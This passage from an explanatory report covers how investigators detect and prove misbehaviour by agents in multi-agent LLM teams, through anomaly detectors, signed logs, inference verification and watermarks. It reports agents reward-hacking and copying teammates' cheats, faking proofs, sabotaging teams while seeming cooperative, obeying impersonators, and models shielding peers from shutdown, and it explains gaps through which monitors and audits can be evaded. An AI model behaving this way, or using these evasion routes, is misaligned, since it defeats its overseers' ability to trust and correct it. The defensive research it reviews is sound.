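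They began with more than 20,000 examples, each of them either sound or flawed in exactly one of six ways: false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For each attention head they take the weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that the last word gives to the *n* words of the message and calculate

(*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Averaging this over the model's layers leaves one number per head, or 32 numbers per message. Six small statistical models each turn those numbers into the probability of one flaw. A-Trust rejects the message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

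In small teams, mostly of four agents, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of the messages in clean runs. A model asked directly to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. Only A-Trust learned from labelled examples, so the comparison is uneven, as it was with the probes that Zheng and colleagues trained to find failed steps.

A-Trust is weakest at detecting factual errors. On the original examples, its factual score wrongly flagged 33% of the messages that had no factual errors, so He, Dai and colleagues send borderline cases to a model with web search. A-Trust is of limited use in the permits case because the wrong column is a factual error, and attention patterns can't show what is on the city's page.

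The detector is more reliable over a longer run of an agent's messages. He, Dai and colleagues removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 tasks, an early example of a score kept across tasks. This caught every attacker and no honest agents. But an agent that misbehaves in only half its messages would probably escape. Even if A-Trust flagged every bad message and no good ones, the agent would have less than a 0.2% chance of exceeding the 80% threshold in 20 messages. He, Dai and colleagues argue that an agent's record would expose such intermittent misbehavior, but they didn't test this.

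### After the error has spread

Honest agents believe what they read, so the number of agents that look guilty grows with every round. Suppose one Searcher falsely announces that the city treats only the left-hand column as final. The Coder uses that column, the Checker approves it "because the city treats it as final", and the Writer repeats the explanation in the report. Four agents are now making the same false claim, and their vectors are so similar that the final pattern doesn't show which one started it. Wang and colleagues concede that some other agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

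Detectors can add to the problem by combining an agent's vector with its neighbours' vectors, which makes agents close to the source look more like it. Pan and colleagues counter this by adding the agent's original vector to the result.

Agents can also pick up bad conduct without an attacker. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six models. The agents had to write code, and one of the tests that checked it was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

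When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed what each teammate had submitted and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated (133 of 408), although the file was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got the same sentence and an empty file, 44% cheated (30 of 68). An investigator who blamed the first agents to cheat would have missed a cause in the system's design.

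Agents did copy each other's cheating in later rounds. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent copying, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to make the checking software accept unproved statements. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes.

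Agents may behave alike without having copied one another. In another incident, agents found suggestions for exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of copying because they compare agents that saw a cheat with similar agents working alone.

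To find the origin, an investigator needs to know the order of events. Scores from the first round are more useful than scores from the last, and the earliest message containing a false claim is more useful than either. In the DeepMind case, an investigator could find the first fraudulent proof from a dated history of the library, but not by comparing how the agents behaved at the end.

### When the odd one out is right

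A detector that looks for the odd one out can also remove the only agents that are right. Suppose that three of the five Searchers in the earlier example copy the 2023 column, and the similarities stay the same. Each of the three wrong Searchers scores −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6)/5 = −0.80, and each of the two right ones scores −(1 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/5 = −0.74. The software now flags the two with the correct figures, and cutting them off leaves a team that agrees on the wrong answer.

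Pan and colleagues openly state that this approach assumes most agents in a conversation are benign. That assumption could fail if an attacker corrupted a majority of the agents, or if several copies of one model made the same ordinary mistake.

Agents that object to misconduct may stand out too. About 24% of the DeepMind agents acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak. They audited the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints. These messages differ sharply from routine proofs, so a detector might well flag the whistleblowers as suspects.

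A-Trust is less prone to this error because it judges each message without comparing it with the majority. When He, Dai and colleagues made three of the four agents malicious, A-Trust still caught 75% to 84% of the bad messages, but false alarms rose to about 15%. An operator can also protect a lone dissenting agent by checking its claim against the source before cutting the agent off.

### Few culprits among many agents

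Most flagged agents will be honest if malicious agents are rare. Suppose 2 agents out of 100 are malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious agents and 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 malicious agents and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 honest ones, so only 1.8/6.7, or about 27%, of the flagged agents are malicious.

That is above the 20% threshold for an accusation in the earlier example, but below the 90% one. To reach 90% with the same detection rate, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of honest agents.

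This problem doesn't show up in published tests because attackers make up a large share of their teams. Shi and colleagues, following the earlier papers, put three attackers in a team of eight. In such a team, the same imaginary detector would flag 2.7 malicious agents and 0.25 honest ones on average, so 92% of its alarms would be correct. The AUC doesn't reflect the difference either, since it doesn't depend on how common attackers are.

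Message detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when malicious messages are rare. If A-Trust catches 85% of malicious messages and flags 8% of clean ones, and 1 message in 100 is malicious, about 10% of its alarms are correct. SAIGuard's 98.4% would also fall if attacks were rarer than in the test.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If that were true of two runs of the imaginary detector, accusing only the agents flagged both times would leave 1.62 malicious agents and about 0.25 honest ones, so 87% of the accusations would be correct. But an honest agent with an unusual job will probably look unusual both times. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the log or a replay. The detector is still useful for narrowing 100 suspects to about seven before that check.

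### Agents that hide their intent

The attackers in most of these tests make little effort to seem helpful. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied agents that sabotage a team while appearing to cooperate. They instructed one agent in each team to behave in one of four ways:

- defend a reasonable but inferior solution;
- gradually shift the discussion to a different question;
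- present false information as common knowledge;
- delay the work with needless detail.

The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and worked on six sets of tasks. In teams without a leader, false information reduced the share of programming tasks solved from 84% to 55%, and shifting the question reduced it to 51%. Delay hardly affected accuracy but made the team use more tokens. On a general-knowledge test, token use rose from 6,500 to about 10,900 per question. An investigator who looks only at wrong answers would miss an agent that causes delay.

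Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, is based on personality tests and police interviews. A language model reads an agent's role and early messages, scores it from 1 to 10 on six traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, and updates the scores as the work continues. If the scores change by more than 1 point on average, the detector questions the agent, basing each new question on the previous answers. It then decides whether to accuse the agent based on the size of the final change in its scores. This is a problem when an agent misleads the others from its first message, because that also distorts the starting scores.

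Across the four behaviours and three ways of organising a team, 75% to 84% of the agents that AgentXposed accused were malicious, and it found 56% to 78% of the malicious ones, giving F1 scores of 65 to 81. Agents that defended an inferior solution were the easiest to detect, and those that caused delay were the hardest. Hiding the intent made detection harder. For two kinds of undisguised attack, F1 was above 89 in teams with a central coordinator.

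These results come from agents running on a small 2024 model, with one malicious agent in every attacked team. A stronger model might hide its intent better, but it might also ask better questions. Xie and colleagues found that AgentXposed did better than versions based on other personality tests, but that comparison doesn't show how G-Safeguard or BlindGuard would handle the same agents. Both depend on differences in the text, and no detector that sees only the messages can identify a malicious agent that writes exactly what an honest one would.

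In tests with agents that defended inferior solutions, removing the agents that AgentXposed flagged raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points on several sets of knowledge and arithmetic questions. It lowered accuracy on programming tasks, perhaps because the team then had one fewer agent. Keeping the flagged agent in the team and reminding it of its role and task raised accuracy on the programming tasks by 2 to 4 points.

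## Proving misbehaviour with signed messages and protected logs

The methods described so far give an investigator grounds for suspicion, and most of them assume that the log is accurate. Signed messages and protected logs can prove some kinds of misbehaviour, but not all, even to people who trust neither the accuser nor the accused. Computer scientists developed these techniques for networks of ordinary programs, and not everything about them applies to agents that run on language models.

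### One contradiction, two possible liars

Suppose the Searcher has to send the same twelve figures to the Coder and the Checker. The Checker receives the 2024 column, but the Coder reports that it received the 2023 column. The Searcher may have sent them different figures, or it may have sent the 2024 column to both and the Coder is lying. The Checker receives the same two messages in either case, so it can't tell which agent is to blame.

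*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander and two lieutenants, any one of whom may be a traitor. The goal is a procedure that makes loyal lieutenants act together and, if the commander is loyal, obey his order. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't rule out that Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and the commander is loyal, so he must attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is ordered to retreat must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

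With a fourth general, the loyal generals can act together, because the three lieutenants can compare their orders and follow the majority. Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Acting together doesn't reveal the traitor, though. If Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2 but "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, he doesn't know whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 lied.

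If orders are signed, however, and each lieutenant passes on the one he received, a commander who sent conflicting orders can be caught, because both lieutenants will hold two orders that only he could have signed. This proves equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages where the rules require the same one. In the permits case, the Coder would have to support its accusation with the Searcher's signed message. If the Coder has one that contains the 2023 column, that message and the Checker's copy together prove that the Searcher equivocated. If the Coder can't produce one, its accusation fails.

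The signed text has to include the task and the step number. Otherwise two honest messages could look like a contradiction, for example if the Searcher sent the 2023 column for an earlier task or sent a correction. Signatures also don't help if the Searcher sends the wrong column to everyone. Lamport and colleagues point out that their procedures can make all the processors use the same input, but can't make a faulty device's input meaningful.

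### PeerReview

Equivocation is only one way to break the rules. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, extended the idea to any departure from a program's prescribed behaviour that affects the messages other participants receive. Each participant, or node, keeps a log, and a few other nodes act as its witnesses:

1. **Logging.** The node records every message it sends or receives. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*ₖ, a type *t*ₖ (such as "sent") and a content *c*ₖ. The node also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change: *h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ *H*(*c*ₖ)), where ‖ joins the pieces together. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash.
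2. **Commitment.** The sender of a message attaches its current sequence number and hash, both signed. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed number and hash of its own. Each side can now prove that the other logged the exchange, and neither can later rewrite its earlier entries.
3. **Consistency.** Recipients forward these signed hashes to the sender's witnesses, who ask the sender for the matching part of its log. All the hashes have to fit on one chain. A Searcher that keeps one log to show the Coder and another to show the Checker fails this test.
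4. **Audit.** The witnesses load a saved state into their own copy of the node's program, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the log. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference proves that the node departed from it.
5. **Sharing the evidence.** The other nodes collect the evidence and check it for themselves.

A node that has proof of another node's misbehaviour permanently marks that node as exposed. If a node has only failed to acknowledge a message or answer a witness's question, other nodes mark it as suspected until it responds.

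PeerReview needs both verdicts because a missing message doesn't leave the evidence that a wrong one does. A wrong message carries its sender's signature, and the witnesses can show that the correct program would not have sent it. But if the Checker never receives any figures, the Searcher may have withheld them or the network may have lost them. PeerReview therefore sends the unanswered message again through the witnesses. An honest node can clear itself by acknowledging the message, and the other nodes can refuse to deal with a silent node until it does so.

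Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a node never acknowledges a correct node's message, every correct node eventually suspects that node permanently. It also means that if a rule-breaking message affects a correct node, even through intermediaries, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty node involved. This may not be the node that started the misbehaviour, since an accomplice can hide the original message. Accuracy means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one permanently. An exposure can therefore justify removing an agent even where a false accusation would do far more harm than missing the culprit.

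These guarantees rest on six assumptions:

- The programs are deterministic.
- Messages between correct nodes get through if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- Nobody can forge a correct node's signature, and each key belongs to one known identity.
- The witnesses have a reference copy of each node's program.
- Either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

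If only the last assumption fails, some misbehaviour may escape, but innocent nodes remain safe.

More witnesses make that failure less likely but cost more. If a fraction *φ* of *N* nodes is faulty and the operator accepts a probability *P* that some node has only faulty witnesses, each node needs about

ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *φ*

witnesses. For 100 nodes, a fifth of them faulty, and a *P* of 1%, that is 6 witnesses each, compared with 20 for certainty. In a test on an email system, five witnesses per node raised average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

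PeerReview can't check what a node observes outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which only another station or a satellite image could contradict. The same problem arises when a Searcher falsely reports the contents of the city's page, and the remedy is for someone else to save a copy of the page.

### How many culprits can be proved

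Groups of computers often use an agreement protocol to settle on a single value, and a team of agents could do the same to decide which figures to accept. Many of these protocols use *n* = 3*t* + 1 participants, called replicas, and guarantee agreement as long as no more than *t* misbehave. If more than *t* misbehave, two honest replicas may accept conflicting values. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how many of the misbehaving replicas an investigator can then prove guilty.

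In the simplest case, both values win in the same round of voting. Each needs 2*t* + 1 signed votes, so at least

2(2*t* + 1) − (3*t* + 1) = *t* + 1

replicas must have voted for both. Honest replicas vote only once per round, so the two sets of votes prove that every replica in the overlap is guilty. With four replicas, for example, each value needs three votes, and at least two replicas voted twice.

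Conflicting results from different rounds are harder to investigate, because an honest replica may change its vote once it learns that enough others have not committed to the old value. The culprits are those that committed to the old value and later reported that they had not. To prove this, an investigator needs evidence of both acts, and some protocols don't keep it:

| Protocol | Honest replicas whose records are enough | Culprits that can be proved |
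|---|---|---|
| PBFT, all messages signed | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| PBFT, votes authenticated with shared keys | no number is enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, votes include an earlier round number | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash instead | *t* + 1 | *t* + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | all of them | 1 |
| Algorand | no number is enough | 0 |

The two versions of PBFT, a classic 1990s protocol, differ in how replicas authenticate votes. One uses a shared key, which assures the recipient that a vote is genuine. But the recipient could have produced the same authentication code itself, so the vote can't prove to an outsider who sent it. The versions of HotStuff differ only in what a vote records about the earlier result that justified it. All the versions are equally safe while at most *t* replicas misbehave, so a designer could easily choose one without noticing that it leaves no evidence.

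Even the best versions of these proofs have limits. Sheng and colleagues show that when more than 2*t* of the 3*t* + 1 replicas are faulty, an investigator can't prove any of them guilty. When messages arrive within a known time, a protocol can work with only 2*t* + 1 replicas, but then an investigator can never prove more than one guilty. Many databases use simpler protocols, such as Raft and Paxos, which assume that machines may crash but never send false messages, so a single machine that does can break them. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) describes how to modify Raft and Paxos so that an audit can identify a culprit.

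All these proofs can show only that an agent broke the voting rules. If five Searchers misread the page in the same way and each vote once for the wrong column, they have followed the protocol, so the proofs cannot identify them as faulty.

### What an agent's signature covers

Before an agent can sign anything, it needs a key and an identity tied to it. Many proposals use two web standards. A decentralized identifier is a name whose owner proves control of it with a key, and a verifiable credential is a statement about the owner signed by someone else, such as a statement of which company operates the agent. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents a prototype in which agents prove ownership of their identifiers at the start of a conversation and then exchange credentials. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) adds a check that an agent's context and capabilities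 are still valid when it interacts with another agent.

An action signed with an agent's private key proves only that somebody used the key, although *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes such an action as "an incorruptible proof". The software around the language model normally does the signing, so anyone who controls that software, or has copied the key, can sign in the agent's name.

The signature also does not show whether the agent was faulty, compromised or malicious. *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews these standards, concludes that none of them can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. After a failure, the standards are mainly useful for connecting a message to a company that investigators can ask to explain it.

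### A sealed log can still be false

The program that runs an agent and calls its tools, known as the harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the harness itself adds to. (A language model judged the frameworks' code, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts.)

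A hash chain doesn't detect log entries that were false when written. Dai and colleagues added one to the coding tool aider and made the tool falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the tool wrote it. PeerReview is better protected because the other party to each exchange holds a signed receipt.

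Logs can be misleading even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the logs showed that the logs were incomplete.

Careful readers often miss such changes. In the best result, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the logs that Dai and colleagues had altered and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. The models could name the fault in the agent's work in up to 91% of runs, but they overestimated how much of their evidence came from anything besides the agent's own words. An investigator who relies on a model's reading of the log may therefore get a confident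 explanation of events that never happened.

Dai and colleagues detected altered logs by running the harness inside a sandbox that kept its own ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger with the log revealed entries that had been omitted from the log or invented. Using rules fixed before the runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The ledger is only useful if the suspect can't alter it too. The model provider's stored copy of every call matched the ledger exactly, so it may already serve as an independent record.

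Comparing logs can also prove misbehaviour when a message is missing from one of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before an agent sends them. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. The missing record proves a violation if that server's log is complete for the period, but if part of the log has been lost, the question can't be settled.

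Standards for agent logs cover later changes more thoroughly than omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the entries it receives but explicitly does not guarantee that it receives every event. Zhao examines a draft internet standard that requires logs to reveal tampering but omits details such as an email's recipient from its minimum list of fields. The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from August 2028 for regulated products. These rules do not specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

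### Checking that the stated model wrote the message

Even a complete log doesn't allow the kind of audit PeerReview performs, because language models aren't deterministic in practice. Some of the variation is deliberate, since the software picks each token partly at random. Haeberlen and colleagues handled randomness in ordinary programs by logging the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Du and Chen likewise record the seed and a hash of the model in Audita.

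Rounding causes the remaining differences between an original run and a rerun. A computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs when it answered the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always chose its top-scoring token. The guarantee for agents in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore covers what the log recorded at the time, not what a rerun would produce.

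An auditor can instead keep the recorded text fixed and test whether the stated model would have produced it from the stated input. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, compressed to 258 bytes. The auditor runs the recorded text through the same model, which is much faster than generating it again, and compares the results with the fingerprints. One of the tests rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ substantially in size.

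In tests with different hardware and software, no more than 28 numbers differed when the provider was honest. More than 120 differed when the provider used another model. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompt, telling the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid talking about poverty or praise tacos. This could help with one of the hardest distinctions in the permits case, because if the vendor secretly told the Searcher to understate construction, the fingerprints should not match the prompt that the vendor disclosed. Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are harder to detect.

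A vendor could get round this check by generating the message with the hidden instruction, then running the finished text through the model with the disclosed prompt and saving the fingerprints from that second run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints show only that the model could process the text in this way, not that it generated the text.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words by fixing the seed. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. The software adds a random amount and picks the token with the highest total,

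*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *T* is the temperature and the seed determines every *g*ᵢ. An auditor with the same model, input and seed calculates the same totals, apart from rounding. The evidence against a recorded token is the gap between the highest total and that token's total. If the auditor's top choice is "8" with a total of 21.3 and the log contains "1" with a total of 9.1, the gap is 12.2. The gap is zero when they match, which happened for over 98% of tokens when the provider was honest.

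The seed has to be fixed before the run. Otherwise the provider could try many seeds and keep one that gave the output it wanted.

Most of the evidence comes from combining many tokens. Token-DiFR needed about 300 to detect reliably that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, and between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect a subtler saving in the model's working memory. Many agents' messages are shorter than that. An investigator can pool a vendor's messages to check whether it normally runs the stated model, but the result is weaker evidence about the one message in dispute. A single altered digit might leave a large gap if the model strongly preferred another digit, but Karvonen and colleagues tested changes to the whole service, not edits to one message.

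Both methods require the auditor to have the model's weights, which companies with closed models won't hand over. Cryptographic proofs can remove this requirement, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one earlier system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems reduce the computation by checking only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model, commits to a record of its calculations for each answer, and must prove the calculations an auditor selects. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

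Sampling works well against a provider that cheats constantly to save money. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model using strangers' computers, checked a random share of their work with TOPLOC and penalised bad results. But if an auditor checks 5% of messages, an agent that lies once has a 95% chance of escaping detection. After a failure, the investigator can check the disputed message directly if the agent's operator saved the necessary data for every message.

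If the Searcher's message passes such a check, the investigator can look for the cause in the recorded input. If she finds nothing there, she can't use the check to tell an honest mistake from a tendency the model learned in training.

A pass also identifies only the model and its input. If three Searchers run on the same model with the same prompt and read the same page, a message from any of them would pass as the work of the other two. The investigator would have to tell them apart by their signatures, which works only if each Searcher has its own key.

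## When agents can pass for one another

Suppose the Orchestrator sends three Searchers to the city's page and one returns the 2023 column. Three things could keep an investigator from finding out what happened. One Searcher may have sent the message under another's name. The log may have lost the names, and if all three Searchers run on the same model, their writing may not show who wrote what. Or the investigator may know which Searcher sent the message, but not whether it made a mistake or is a saboteur whose errors look like mistakes. Signatures protect against false names and watermarks can restore missing ones, but neither shows whether an error was deliberate.

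### Using another agent's name

According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify one another by the conversation and role descriptions. Anyone who can write into the conversation can imitate both.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on Discord in which an attacker took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel the agent already used with its owner, it checked the account's user ID and refused to obey. In a new channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. Someone who later read only the second channel would see orders that appeared to come from the owner.

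Text can also pass as coming from a different kind of source. The software labels everything a model reads as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which a tool returned text that imitated a user's message. For several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, the text passed as the user's over 95% of the time, even though the correct label was available to the model. After such an attack, the log may show the correct source of an instruction even though the agent misidentified it, so an investigator should trust the label over the agent's account of who gave the instruction.

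*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses "impersonation" for a cruder attack, in which a harmful request falsely claims authority with a phrase such as "As requested by the admin". No agent posed as another agent. In teams whose agents hand work to one another freely, these requests succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models. The claim of authority may have added little, since harmful instructions in Magentic-One succeeded about 80% of the time with or without it.

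Signed messages stop one agent from writing under another's name, as long as each agent has its own key and keeps it secret. They don't stop an agent from lying about its abilities under its own name. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025), this kind of deception is likely to persist because agents that connect directly have no way to check each other's abilities.

### Recognising an agent by its writing

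When agents' names are missing, their writing may still reveal which model they are. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They showed these texts, one at a time, to other models that had no list of candidates and no web access. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

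For the other eight developers, they were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, perhaps because those models were trained on output from Claude and GPT. An investigator who relied on style could therefore blame a Claude agent for a Kimi agent's message, even if nobody had tried to frame the Claude agent.

Messages in an agent team are more uniform than stories, since each agent has a job and a format to follow. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models can be recognised from uniform text by having several of them analyse the same political statements under the same instructions, with their names hidden. A small classifier trained on such texts recognised the model family with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 on statements it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly about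 70% of the time with no examples and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled ones. Some clues were obvious, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Dietrich worried about favouritism because earlier studies had found that models inflate the scores of other models to protect them from being switched off. If a language model reads the log, deleting the agents' names may not make the model impartial, since it could still recognise an agent by its style.

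Style can also mislead. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that models have recognisable default styles but can take on personas that write quite differently. These tests also all compare different models, whereas the three Searchers run on the same model.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, studied teams whose agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. They joined the agents' messages into one text, removed the names, and asked GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 to mark which agent had written which part. With four agents, the two models assigned 28% to 32% of the tokens correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. With six agents, they assigned 19% to 22% correctly, compared with 17%.

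A statistical method that compared each passage with a profile of each agent did much better, at 73% to 77%. So agents that share a model can still differ in what they write about, and an investigator with samples of each agent's work can use those differences to tell the agents apart. She would have much less evidence for distinguishing three Searchers with the same job.

### The limit on telling two agents apart

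Let *P* be the probability distribution of one agent's output in a given situation, and *Q* that of another agent. An investigator sees an output and has to say who wrote it. Let *α* be the probability that she names the second agent when the first wrote it, and *β* the probability of the opposite error. For the best possible test,

*α* + *β* = 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*), where TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

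TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Deciding by coin toss gives *α* + *β* = 1. If two Searchers run on the same model with the same instructions and read the same page, *P* and *Q* are identical, and no test of their messages can do better than a coin toss, however intelligent the reader.

Small differences add up over many messages. The usual way to track this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)], whose unit is the nat. The divergence for *n* independent messages is *n* times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance:

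TV ≤ √(*nD*/2).

Suppose two agents differ by 0.01 nats per message, and the investigator wants a distance of 0.9, so that her two error probabilities add up to 0.1. She needs √(0.005*n*) to be at least 0.9, which means at least 162 messages. The real number is often higher. If each message yields a score that follows a bell curve, and the two agents' curves are just far enough apart to give 0.01 nats, she needs about 540 messages.

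The limit applies only to the evidence the investigator examines. Two messages may be indistinguishable as text but have different signatures, or the logs may show that the agents that sent them received different pages.

### An ordinary error or hidden sabotage

A saboteur can hide in the same way. Suppose honest Searchers get 5% of their lookups wrong, and a malicious one spoils a few more on purpose, so that its total is 8%. For a single lookup, the distance between the two is 0.03. The investigator can check many of the suspect's outputs and test whether its error rate is above 5%. To have an 80% chance of catching the saboteur, with a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent, she needs about

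*n* = [1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 383

checked outputs. By then the saboteur will have spoiled about 11 of them deliberately. If it is more patient and keeps its total at 6%, she needs about 3,100. And these figures assume she already knows that the normal rate is 5%. If she has to measure it on an honest agent, telling 8% from 5% takes about 834 outputs from each.

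A single failure is very weak evidence of intent. An error is 8/5 = 1.6 times as likely from the saboteur as from an honest agent. If the investigator initially put the chance of sabotage at 10%, one wrong column raises it to about 15%, which is below even the 20% threshold for an accusation in the earlier example.

She needs fewer checks if she knows what a saboteur would want. Suppose honest errors overstate and understate construction equally often, while the sabotage always understates it. An honest agent then understates the figures in 2.5% of lookups and the saboteur in 5.5%. Counting only understatements cuts the number of checks from 383 to about 224. But she has to choose which direction to count before looking at the errors, because almost any set of errors has some pattern.

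### A hidden signal for each agent

Missing names are easier to deal with than hidden motives, because the operator can make identical agents differ on purpose. Nian and colleagues do this with a watermark, a statistical signal in the text that somebody with the right key can detect. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, is for cases where the log is gone and only the final text is left, for example after somebody has pasted it into a report. It works as follows:

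1. **Marking.** Each agent has its own secret key. Before the agent picks a token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to shuffle the vocabulary. It then slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others, following a pattern that also comes from the key.
2. **Scoring.** An auditor holds all the keys. For every token *j* and every agent *a*, she repeats the shuffle and looks up *x*ⱼ(*a*), which shows how strongly *a*'s key favoured that token. She averages this over a sliding window of 64 tokens: *f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/64) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*). The average should be clearly positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others.
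3. **Finding the joins.** At each position she takes the lead *z*ₜ of the highest-scoring agent over the runner-up. She adds up how far the lead departs from its mean, *C*ₜ = Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*), and marks a join where |*C*ₜ| is largest, if it exceeds a threshold. Statisticians call this change-point detection.
4. **Naming.** Each segment between two joins goes to the agent whose score dominates it.

In the teams of Llama agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two older text watermarks, adapted by giving each agent its own key, got 74% to 84% right. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using separate keys. The number of keys hardly affects accuracy. With four agents, tripling the auditor's list to 12 keys lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 86.0%. The signal had no clear effect on how well the agents did arithmetic and school mathematics.

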